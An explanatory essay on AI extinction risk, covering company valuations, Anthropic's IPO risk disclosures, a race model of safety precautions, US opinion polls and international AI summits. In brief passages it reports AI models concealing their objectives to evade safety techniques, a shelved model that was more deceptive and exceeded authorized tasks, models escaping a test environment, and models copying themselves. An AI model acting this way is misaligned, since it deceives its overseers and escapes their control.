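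Companies that specialize in AI models are growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). After its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). That is 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so most of the valuation depends on growth that has not happened yet.

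OpenAI is still private and plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion in June. By November, investors reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion, on revenue of about $50 billion a year (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Both companies have also committed to buying computing power on a large scale. OpenAI's commitments exceeded $665 billion in July. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion. The companies have to keep growing to pay for these commitments, which makes it harder for them to slow down.

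### A cost that nobody could collect

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of what the companies leave out of their accounts. At $10 million per life, one added percentage point of extinction risk costs Americans alone

$$1\% \times \$10 \text{ million} \times 340 \text{ million} = \$34 \text{ trillion}.$$

That is more than the US economy produces in a year and 19 times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. If the government could charge a company in advance for the risk it adds, Anthropic's entire market value would pay for about 0.05 percentage points of risk, or 1 chance in 1,900. This comparison is a little unfair because market value leaves out what customers gain from AI, but even if they gained three times as much as shareholders, the total would cover only 0.2 percentage points.

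Factory owners have a reason not to poison a river, because the neighbors can sue for damages. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Even if a disaster spared most people, the damages could easily exceed everything the company owned, and shareholders would lose only what they had invested. Governments sometimes deal with this by making companies buy insurance, and the insurer then insists on precautions. But Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

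That warning comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic published it on October 26. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In that section, Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It also says that its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

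Investors may sue over a danger they were not told about, so companies have a legal reason to make these lists thorough. This makes the warnings weaker evidence of what executives believe than a voluntary statement would be. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company says little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

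### How a race lowers safety

The $34 trillion applies only to risk that a company adds, and a company adds little if a rival would soon build the same system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how such a race affects the precautions each competitor takes.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a competition between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it dislikes losing to that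 team.

Suppose the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to cut corners as long as

$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

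Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level of 0.4. Winning would then be worth 0.4 to the rival, while losing would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, where winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the rival. The leader then wins, with a 60% probability of disaster.

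| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Disaster if e = 0.2 | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The race is safer when the leading team is far ahead or its rival doesn't mind losing. More teams make it more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in ability. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and e, which measures how much teams mind losing, is 0.5, the average probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

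Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. If the two teams in that example knew nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, the probability of disaster would fall from 67% to 50%. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every new model, so they know fairly well how they compare with their rivals.

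These percentages follow from made-up values of Δ and e, so they are not forecasts. The model also leaves out a lot. It assumes a single race with one finish, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and the company in second place can still make a fortune. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between pairs of teams, and that teams could be unsure of each other's abilities. They also treat precautions only as a delay. But a company that releases an unreliable system may lose customers, which gives it a selfish reason to work on some kinds of safety, though probably not the kinds that matter only in a catastrophe.

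In the model, all the teams agree on how dangerous the technology is, which makes it too optimistic in one respect. A rival that thinks disaster is impossible will drop all its precautions if that lets it win. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 can then stay ahead only by lowering its safety to 0.2, which raises the probability of disaster from 60% to 80%. The wide disagreement among experts may therefore make the race more dangerous, even if the leading team is worried.

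### The argument that others will build it anyway

The companies' usual defense is that someone will build very powerful AI regardless, so careful people should get there first. Sam Altman made this case to Elon Musk in 2015, before they helped found OpenAI. In an email that later became public through a lawsuit, he wrote that AI was almost certainly impossible to stop and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Anthropic's seven founders later left OpenAI and made a similar argument for their own company. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched xAI a few months later.

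Some invented numbers show when the argument works. Suppose that without a careful company, whoever wins the race has a 20% chance of causing an extinction. A careful company joins. It has a one-in-three chance of winning, and if it wins, the risk is only 10%. The overall risk falls to

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10\% + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 20\% \approx 16.7\%,$$

so joining was the right decision. But this assumes that the other companies behave as they would have done anyway. If the extra competitor makes them hurry, and their risk rises from 20% to 25%, the overall risk goes back to 20% and the careful company has achieved nothing. If their risk rises to 30%, the careful company has made the world more dangerous.

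The history of the industry supports the second part of this. Each new company brought more money into the industry and gave the existing companies another rival to worry about. The careful company may also be less careful than it planned. In the race model, its lead limits how much safety it can maintain, however worried its founders are. Staying ahead takes money, which it has to earn by selling ever more capable models.

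A careful company can still do some good without winning. It can study the most advanced systems, publish safety methods that rivals adopt, and speak to governments with an authority that outsiders lack. These benefits are hard to measure, and so is how much any one company has sped up the others. Executives have to guess at both, and they will be tempted to favor guesses that justify continuing.

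Employees face the same choice on a smaller scale. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A safety researcher speeds up the race by staying if her main effect is to make her employer's models more reliable and improve its reputation. But if she is the person who would notice that a model is dangerous, her replacement might be less likely to notice. Her resignation alone would hardly slow a company that can replace her within weeks, while a thousand at once could slow it considerably. Mass resignations would also remove some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

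The argument that "others will build it anyway" is also partly self-fulfilling. Suppose each of five companies would stop if the other four did. Each is right that the others will continue, but only because they have no agreement to stop. The argument therefore justifies refusing to stop alone much better than it justifies opposing rules for everyone. A company that sincerely believes the argument should want binding limits on the whole industry, including itself.

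### What the companies did in 2026

By that standard, several of them behaved fairly well in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis backed him.

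Amodei set out the details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires frontier companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and let independent evaluators into their offices. The government could block training that looked too risky. He opposes a general pause, but a company that had a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

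The race model helps explain why competitors might agree on this. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the rival. If a law forced both to take complete precautions, the leader would still win, but the race would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the rival. Both would be better off under the law, although either would be worse off taking complete precautions alone.

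David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The example also gives his charge some support. The leader gains twice as much from the law as the rival does, and the rival loses its only way of catching up. A newcomer would have to satisfy evaluators and regulators that today's leaders never faced while growing.

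But companies that want to keep competitors out usually prefer requirements that are tedious for small firms and easy for large ones. Letting the government stop a training run could cost a leading company billions of dollars. The plan is still only a proposal, and the companies have given up very little by supporting it. It would be informative to see whether they still supported a bill with only the parts that restrict leading companies most, since those parts are the hardest to explain as regulatory capture.

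Their conduct without a law is less impressive. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic indicates in its filing that it will let in evaluators voluntarily but will accept the other limits only if they apply across the industry. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei wants the law to slow down this same process. Anthropic can consistently want a limit for everyone and still move fast until one exists, but by doing so it adds to the pressure that it asks the government to relieve.

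Competition can force Anthropic's founders to put profit first, even though outside investors can't. Mowshowitz explains that the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. He describes Anthropic's 45% revenue growth in the third quarter as disappointing. In a market like that, a company that waited 90 days while nobody else did could lose a lot of customers.

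In September, OpenAI chose on its own to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. This counts against the simplest reading of the race model, in which a company with a close rival cuts its precautions as far as it must to stay ahead. It also supports staying, against Bengio's advice, since people inside the company had to run the tests and act on the results.

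The sacrifice was fairly small, though. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so commercial caution and concern for humanity may both have favored the decision. Between the two releases, OpenAI raised money at a far higher valuation than in June, so the decision evidently did not deter investors. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety researchers wanted to stop.

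### What investors seem to expect

Investors can buy AI companies at current prices without expecting AI to transform the economy. At 20 times yearly profit, a common ratio for a successful company, a value of $1.75 trillion corresponds to profits of about $88 billion a year. Someone who buys Anthropic's shares at that value only has to believe that it will earn about two-thirds of the nearly $134 billion Microsoft earned in its latest fiscal year.

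Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, may be a better indicator of whether people expect explosive growth or extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that either expectation should raise these rates. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be either ten times richer or dead in 2036, and those who expect to be richer may prefer to borrow. In both cases fewer people lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

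In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is roughly

$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g,$$

where ρ is people's ordinary impatience, g is the growth in consumption that they expect, and δ and γ are the annual extinction risk and risk aversion from Jones's models. The table uses an impatience of 1% and a risk aversion of 1.

| What people expect over the period of the loan | Real interest rate |
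|---|---|
| Growth of 2%, no extinction risk | 3% |
| Growth of 2%, extinction risk of 5% spread over a century | 3.05% |
| Growth of 2%, extinction risk of 1% a year | 4% |
| Growth of 4 to 5%, as Moll and Imas suggest | 5 to 6% |
| Growth of 10% | 11% |
| Growth of 30% | 31% |

In September 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.65%. Yang (2026) reported on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that this was the highest since 2008, but it is still far below 11%. Taken at face value, the yield implies that investors as a group don't expect annual growth close to 10% over the next decade.

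The test is much weaker for extinction. Even Hubinger's estimate would add only about one percentage point to the rate, and the AI researchers' median would add a twentieth of a point. Ordinary events can easily hide changes of that size, so nobody can infer investors' beliefs about extinction from the rate. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term yields were rising partly because of AI spending plans, which increase demand for borrowing, and partly because of inflation caused by oil prices. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have debated how AI affects interest rates. One of its governors argued in 2025 that tariffs were pulling the underlying rate down.

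*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, to try to isolate the effect of AI. If new models had made investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. They fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In a simple model, this means each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, made them expect slower growth, or did some of both. Bond prices can't show whether investors expect extinction or limitless abundance, because either would make money useless.

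Investors seem unlikely to have concluded from GPT-4 that AI was less important than they had thought. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* instead attributes a similar fall in yields to investors who expected AI to improve the government's finances and so considered its bonds safer. Whichever explanation is right, these releases are now at least two years old, and much stronger models have followed.

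In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that low long-term interest rates mean investors are either right that transformative AI is decades away or badly wrong about how soon it will arrive. Markets usually correct mistakes because people who spot them can profit. For example, a trader who foresees explosive growth can profit by betting on higher interest rates. The same bet is less useful to someone who foresees extinction, because it pays only if other investors become frightened well before the end, and there would be little time to spend the winnings. So interest rates could fail to reflect the risk of extinction even if many well-informed traders took it seriously.

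Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the link between growth and interest rates because "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI makes today's goods plentiful, people have less reason to save. If it leads to a treatment in 2036 that adds thirty healthy years of life, they may save as much as they can to afford it. People who worry that AI will take their jobs may also save more. This extra saving would hold interest rates down even if investors expected enormous changes.

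Share prices contain even less information about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi's model implies that the price of a share relative to a safe bond depends only on what investors expect if the world survives. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic will help to end the world. If that happened, its shares would be worthless, but so would her government bonds, house and supermarket shares. Selling Anthropic would not protect her, so she may as well own it for the profits she would earn in the other 80% of cases. Fear of extinction therefore makes it no harder for an AI company to raise money than for any other company.

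The events of that autumn fit this reasoning. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word the risk that a company might end civilization. Anthropic published its wording on October 26. Four days later, technology companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, largely because investors worried the industry was spending too much on data centers, and partly because of a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel. In November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares, 155 million more than first planned, at a price above its original range.

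## The warnings of September 2026 and American opinion

Investors kept buying AI shares in the autumn of 2026, but warnings of extinction reached more of the public than before. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked for three years as a researcher at the two companies, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

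Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

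Hubinger gave a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, while Coxon gave a deadline about four years away and no probability. A reader who combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline would infer a 10% chance of extinction by about 2030, which neither had claimed.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI. In the same interview (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight of new models.

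### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. Jan Leike had left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for his post. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million views in two days. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives a later total of more than 7 million for Sharma. Coxon's post therefore had at least 15 times as many views as either of the earlier ones. One person can account for several views, so these figures are better for comparing posts than for counting readers.

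A frightening number can't be the whole explanation, because Geoffrey Hinton had already put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20% after leaving Google in 2023. A close deadline may have helped, though nearer dates did not significantly raise alarm in Menon and Zhang's experiment on job loss.

The support from colleagues was more unusual. People who still worked at the company confirmed the claim under their own names, which made it harder to dismiss as the product of one departing employee's grudge or odd personality. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Newport, who dislikes such warnings, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

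The public had also just heard about real incidents. Two months earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, and Coxon cited recent cyber incidents as evidence of the danger. A similar story had already impressed doubters in the Engagious focus groups.

Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was that many Americans were already angry about data centers. When Hinton resigned, hardly anyone had an opinion about them. By September 2026, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and other polls found at least 71% opposed to a data center in their own area. People who resented the industry for its effect on their bills may have been more willing to believe it was reckless in other ways.

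He also considers an explanation that has little to do with the post's content, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it, and more people hear it. A small accident, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour, can decide whether a cascade starts. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

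These explanations are compatible, and too much changed between February and September to tell how much each contributed. Politicians noticed, and within about two days Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". But Coxon had aimed his main appeal at other AI researchers. As a commentary in Fortune (2026) notes, it was other people on social media who told the public to call their legislators.

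### What pollsters found that month

Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, within a week of the resignation (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Quinnipiac University released its poll on September 30.

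| Question | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | Politico, in The Express Tribune | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Which concerns you more? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 52% humans using AI to do harm, 33% autonomous AI agents |
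| Should AI development pause or continue? | Politico, in The Express Tribune | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| What should US companies do about powerful AI? (four options) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 30% stop until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% support, 9% oppose |
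| How fast is AI developing? | AP-NORC, in Labow | 64% too fast, about a quarter at the right pace, 8% too slowly |

Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but fewer than half wanted it to stop. Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and carrying on, while Quinnipiac's included the option of slowing down, which was more popular than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

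The 17% who thought destruction "almost certain" may not have expected it soon, because the risk was that AI would "eventually" destroy humanity. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll may also include people who, like the invented respondent Dana, are very concerned about a risk they consider small.

People seem to have believed the warnings without trusting the executives who repeated them. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who said AI could kill humanity meant it, while 26% thought it was marketing. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. So at least roughly a quarter of Americans must have distrusted these leaders in general but thought they were sincere about this. That is reasonable, since a company that admits its product is dangerous appears to be speaking against its own interest.

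### Whether concern had grown since 2023

None of these figures alone shows that the warnings changed anyone's mind. In May, four months before Coxon resigned, 71% of Americans had already told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. The 64% figure from September doesn't show that worry fell, because different pollsters asked and only 2% chose "too slow" in May. The best evidence comes from questions that the same pollster repeats word for word.

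| Share of US adults | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | – | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Liberals concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 42% | – | – | 61% |
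| Conservatives concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 45% | – | – | 44% |

Pew Research Center's latest figures, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), come from a June survey of 3,488 adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) came out in July. These surveys suggest that just before the September warnings, general unease about AI was about the same as in 2023. Most of the increase had happened by 2023, in the months around ChatGPT's release, and only young adults had become steadily more worried since 2024.

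Concern about extinction, by contrast, appears to have fallen. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By November the share was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a share of 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used nearly the same wording. If the surveys are comparable, concern declined as ChatGPT became familiar.

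Since then the worry has come back, but not for everyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who are worried has risen 19 percentage points since 2023, with no real change among conservatives. Both groups have lived through the same progress in AI and could read much of the same news, so neither the progress nor the news can fully explain the difference. Perhaps conservatives followed President Trump, who played down the danger, and liberals reacted against him. If so, a warning about extinction now has to overcome party loyalty as well as disbelief, whereas in 2023 party loyalty was mostly not an obstacle.

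The gap between the parties depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll on September 18 to 21. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Republicans mostly accept that there is some danger but are less likely than Democrats to call it very serious.

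Only one poll question was asked both before and after the warnings. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. YouGov, however, described concern about AI as rising quickly. Coxon's post may have made extinction seem more likely without changing how people expected AI to affect their daily lives. Britain had a similar reaction, judging by the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which was published after that week's warnings.

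### What Americans expect to gain

The public does not seem to weigh extinction against prosperity, as the economists' models do, since few people expect AI to bring prosperity. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, only 19% expected AI to affect the economy positively. Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. Semafor reports that in a Gallup survey, 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years and 6% expected more.

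Medicine was the exception in the Annenberg survey, where 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. That was more than twice the share for any of the six other areas, which included government, the creative arts and household utility costs. CBS News also found optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs. In Jones's calculations, longer lives justify far larger risks than money does, so the benefit that most Americans expect is also the one that would best justify taking such risks. But no pollster asked respondents whether they would accept a 25% chance of extinction in exchange for new cancer drugs, and their hope for the drugs does not show that they would.

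Letting people express mixed feelings about AI changes poll results a lot. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while only 9% said it does more good. Quinnipiac had people choose a side or give no opinion, and 34% chose more good. The questions differ in other ways, since Quinnipiac asked about daily life. But many Americans apparently have no settled opinion of AI, and lean toward optimism about as readily as pessimism when a pollster presses them to choose.

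The low economic expectations help explain why 86% would accept slower development. Delay means lost profit for an investor or a founder, but a truck driver who expects AI to take his job may see it as a few more years of wages. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed one such driver, Ron Theusch of rural Minnesota, who could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

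### Whether people who like AI overlook its risks

In the real world, risks and benefits often go together, since people rarely put up with a dangerous technology unless it does something for them. But in 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they tend to think it is. Psychologists explain this by the affect heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge both risks and benefits by their feelings. Someone who likes nuclear power judges its risks low and its benefits high, and someone who dislikes it does the reverse.

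Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested it in 2000. When people had to answer quickly, the opposition between perceived risk and benefit became stronger. In another experiment, people read about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. Reading that its benefits were large tended to make them think its risks were smaller, although the text had not mentioned risks. Reading that its risks were large tended to lower their opinion of its benefits.

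At first sight, AI looks like a counterexample, because so many Americans expect both. If the same population gave Annenberg's answer on medicine and Quinnipiac's on survival, the share who both expected medical benefits and worried about survival would be at least

$$57\% + 73\% - 100\% = 30\%.$$

But this is compatible with the affect heuristic. If hope and worry were independent, about 42% of people (0.57 × 0.73) would feel both. Any overlap between 30% and 42% would mean that hopeful people worried less than average, as the theory predicts, even though tens of millions of people felt both. Checking whether the overlap is below 42% would require individual people's answers to both questions, which headline percentages from separate polls don't provide.

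Some comparisons between groups do fit the theory. In March 2026, 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves (YouGov, 2026). In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected a very negative impact thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one.

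Concern about extinction seems to follow a different pattern. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If using AI made people like it, and liking it made them discount the danger, frequent users should have been less concerned. Age may explain some of the difference, because young people use AI more and were also more worried about extinction. But feelings about AI alone don't easily explain young adults' views. In May 2026, they were more likely than older Americans to expect economic gains that benefit everyone, and also more likely to fear that AI would replace jobs they depended on.

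Whether people like or dislike AI probably shapes their overall verdict on it, while how powerful they think it will become probably affects how much benefit and harm they expect from it, as it seems to among experts.

The theory also implies that if a frightening message works mainly by making people dislike AI, as Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet may have done, its readers may support a ban on data centers as readily as they support safety tests.

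### Believing in the danger without putting it first

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

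These figures imply something more surprising than the headline. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% did so without prioritizing AI, then only 2% did both. The chance of naming AI as a top issue was therefore

$$\frac{2}{27} \approx 7\%$$

among voters who thought extinction likely, and (6 − 2) / 73 ≈ 5% among everyone else. Rounding makes both results approximate, but a voter's belief that AI would probably wipe out humanity apparently told a pollster almost nothing about whether AI was a priority for that voter. Those who did prioritize it may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

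This is hard to explain by saying that people think the risk is too small. In Coleman and colleagues' study, the median American would make preventing extinction the top priority if its probability were 30%. Anyone who calls extinction likely should be past that threshold, unless they expect it much later. Some respondents may have been expressing a mood when they agreed that extinction was likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's finding that estimates fell sharply when people answered in odds gives this some support.

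Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. He compares it to abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. His own poll hints at the same pattern. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority. For extinction risk, that crisis would have to frighten people but still be survivable.

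Voters also had little reason to name AI as a priority if they saw no way to vote on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In May, two-thirds of Americans told CBS News that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI. A voter who fears extinction but expects neither party to prevent it may sensibly choose a candidate based on health care. This explanation implies that AI could become a priority without a disaster, if one party offered a policy that people believed in and the other opposed it.

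The Argument's poll was taken three months before Coxon resigned. The September polls do not show whether his warning changed voters' priorities, because they measured worry, trust and support for particular rules. AP-NORC's respondents rated the importance of several goals for AI policy, but did not have to rank AI against the cost of living. A fair test would be to ask The Argument's question about the top two issues again and see whether more of the people who expect extinction now choose AI.

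As the midterm elections approached, data centers were a prominent issue in several major races, according to Ortutay and Sanders. A data center is in a specific place, so residents who oppose it can ask a candidate to block it.

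## How governments weighed safety against growth from 2023 to 2026

National governments took up the risk of human extinction from AI in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and have held three more summits since. At Bletchley, 28 countries agreed in writing that AI might cause a catastrophe. The text that 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

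### Four summits

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), countries including the United States and China warned of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or from AI that people fail to control. They did not mention extinction. They praised AI's "enormous global opportunities" and asked for "pro-innovation" rules, but made no promises to limit AI. The practical results were mostly research. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, Britain launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test models, and Yoshua Bengio took charge of a review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

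In Seoul six months later, ministers were more specific. Their statement, which appears in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes "severe risks" from models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers wanted to identify the point at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris. They also listed innovation and inclusivity as priorities alongside safety.

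The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no such proposals. The signers commend the earlier summits' work on safety in one short paragraph, and the only specific danger they promise to keep addressing is the threat to the integrity of information. They give much more space to jobs, energy and wider access to AI. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signers, though the published list names Estonia twice. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

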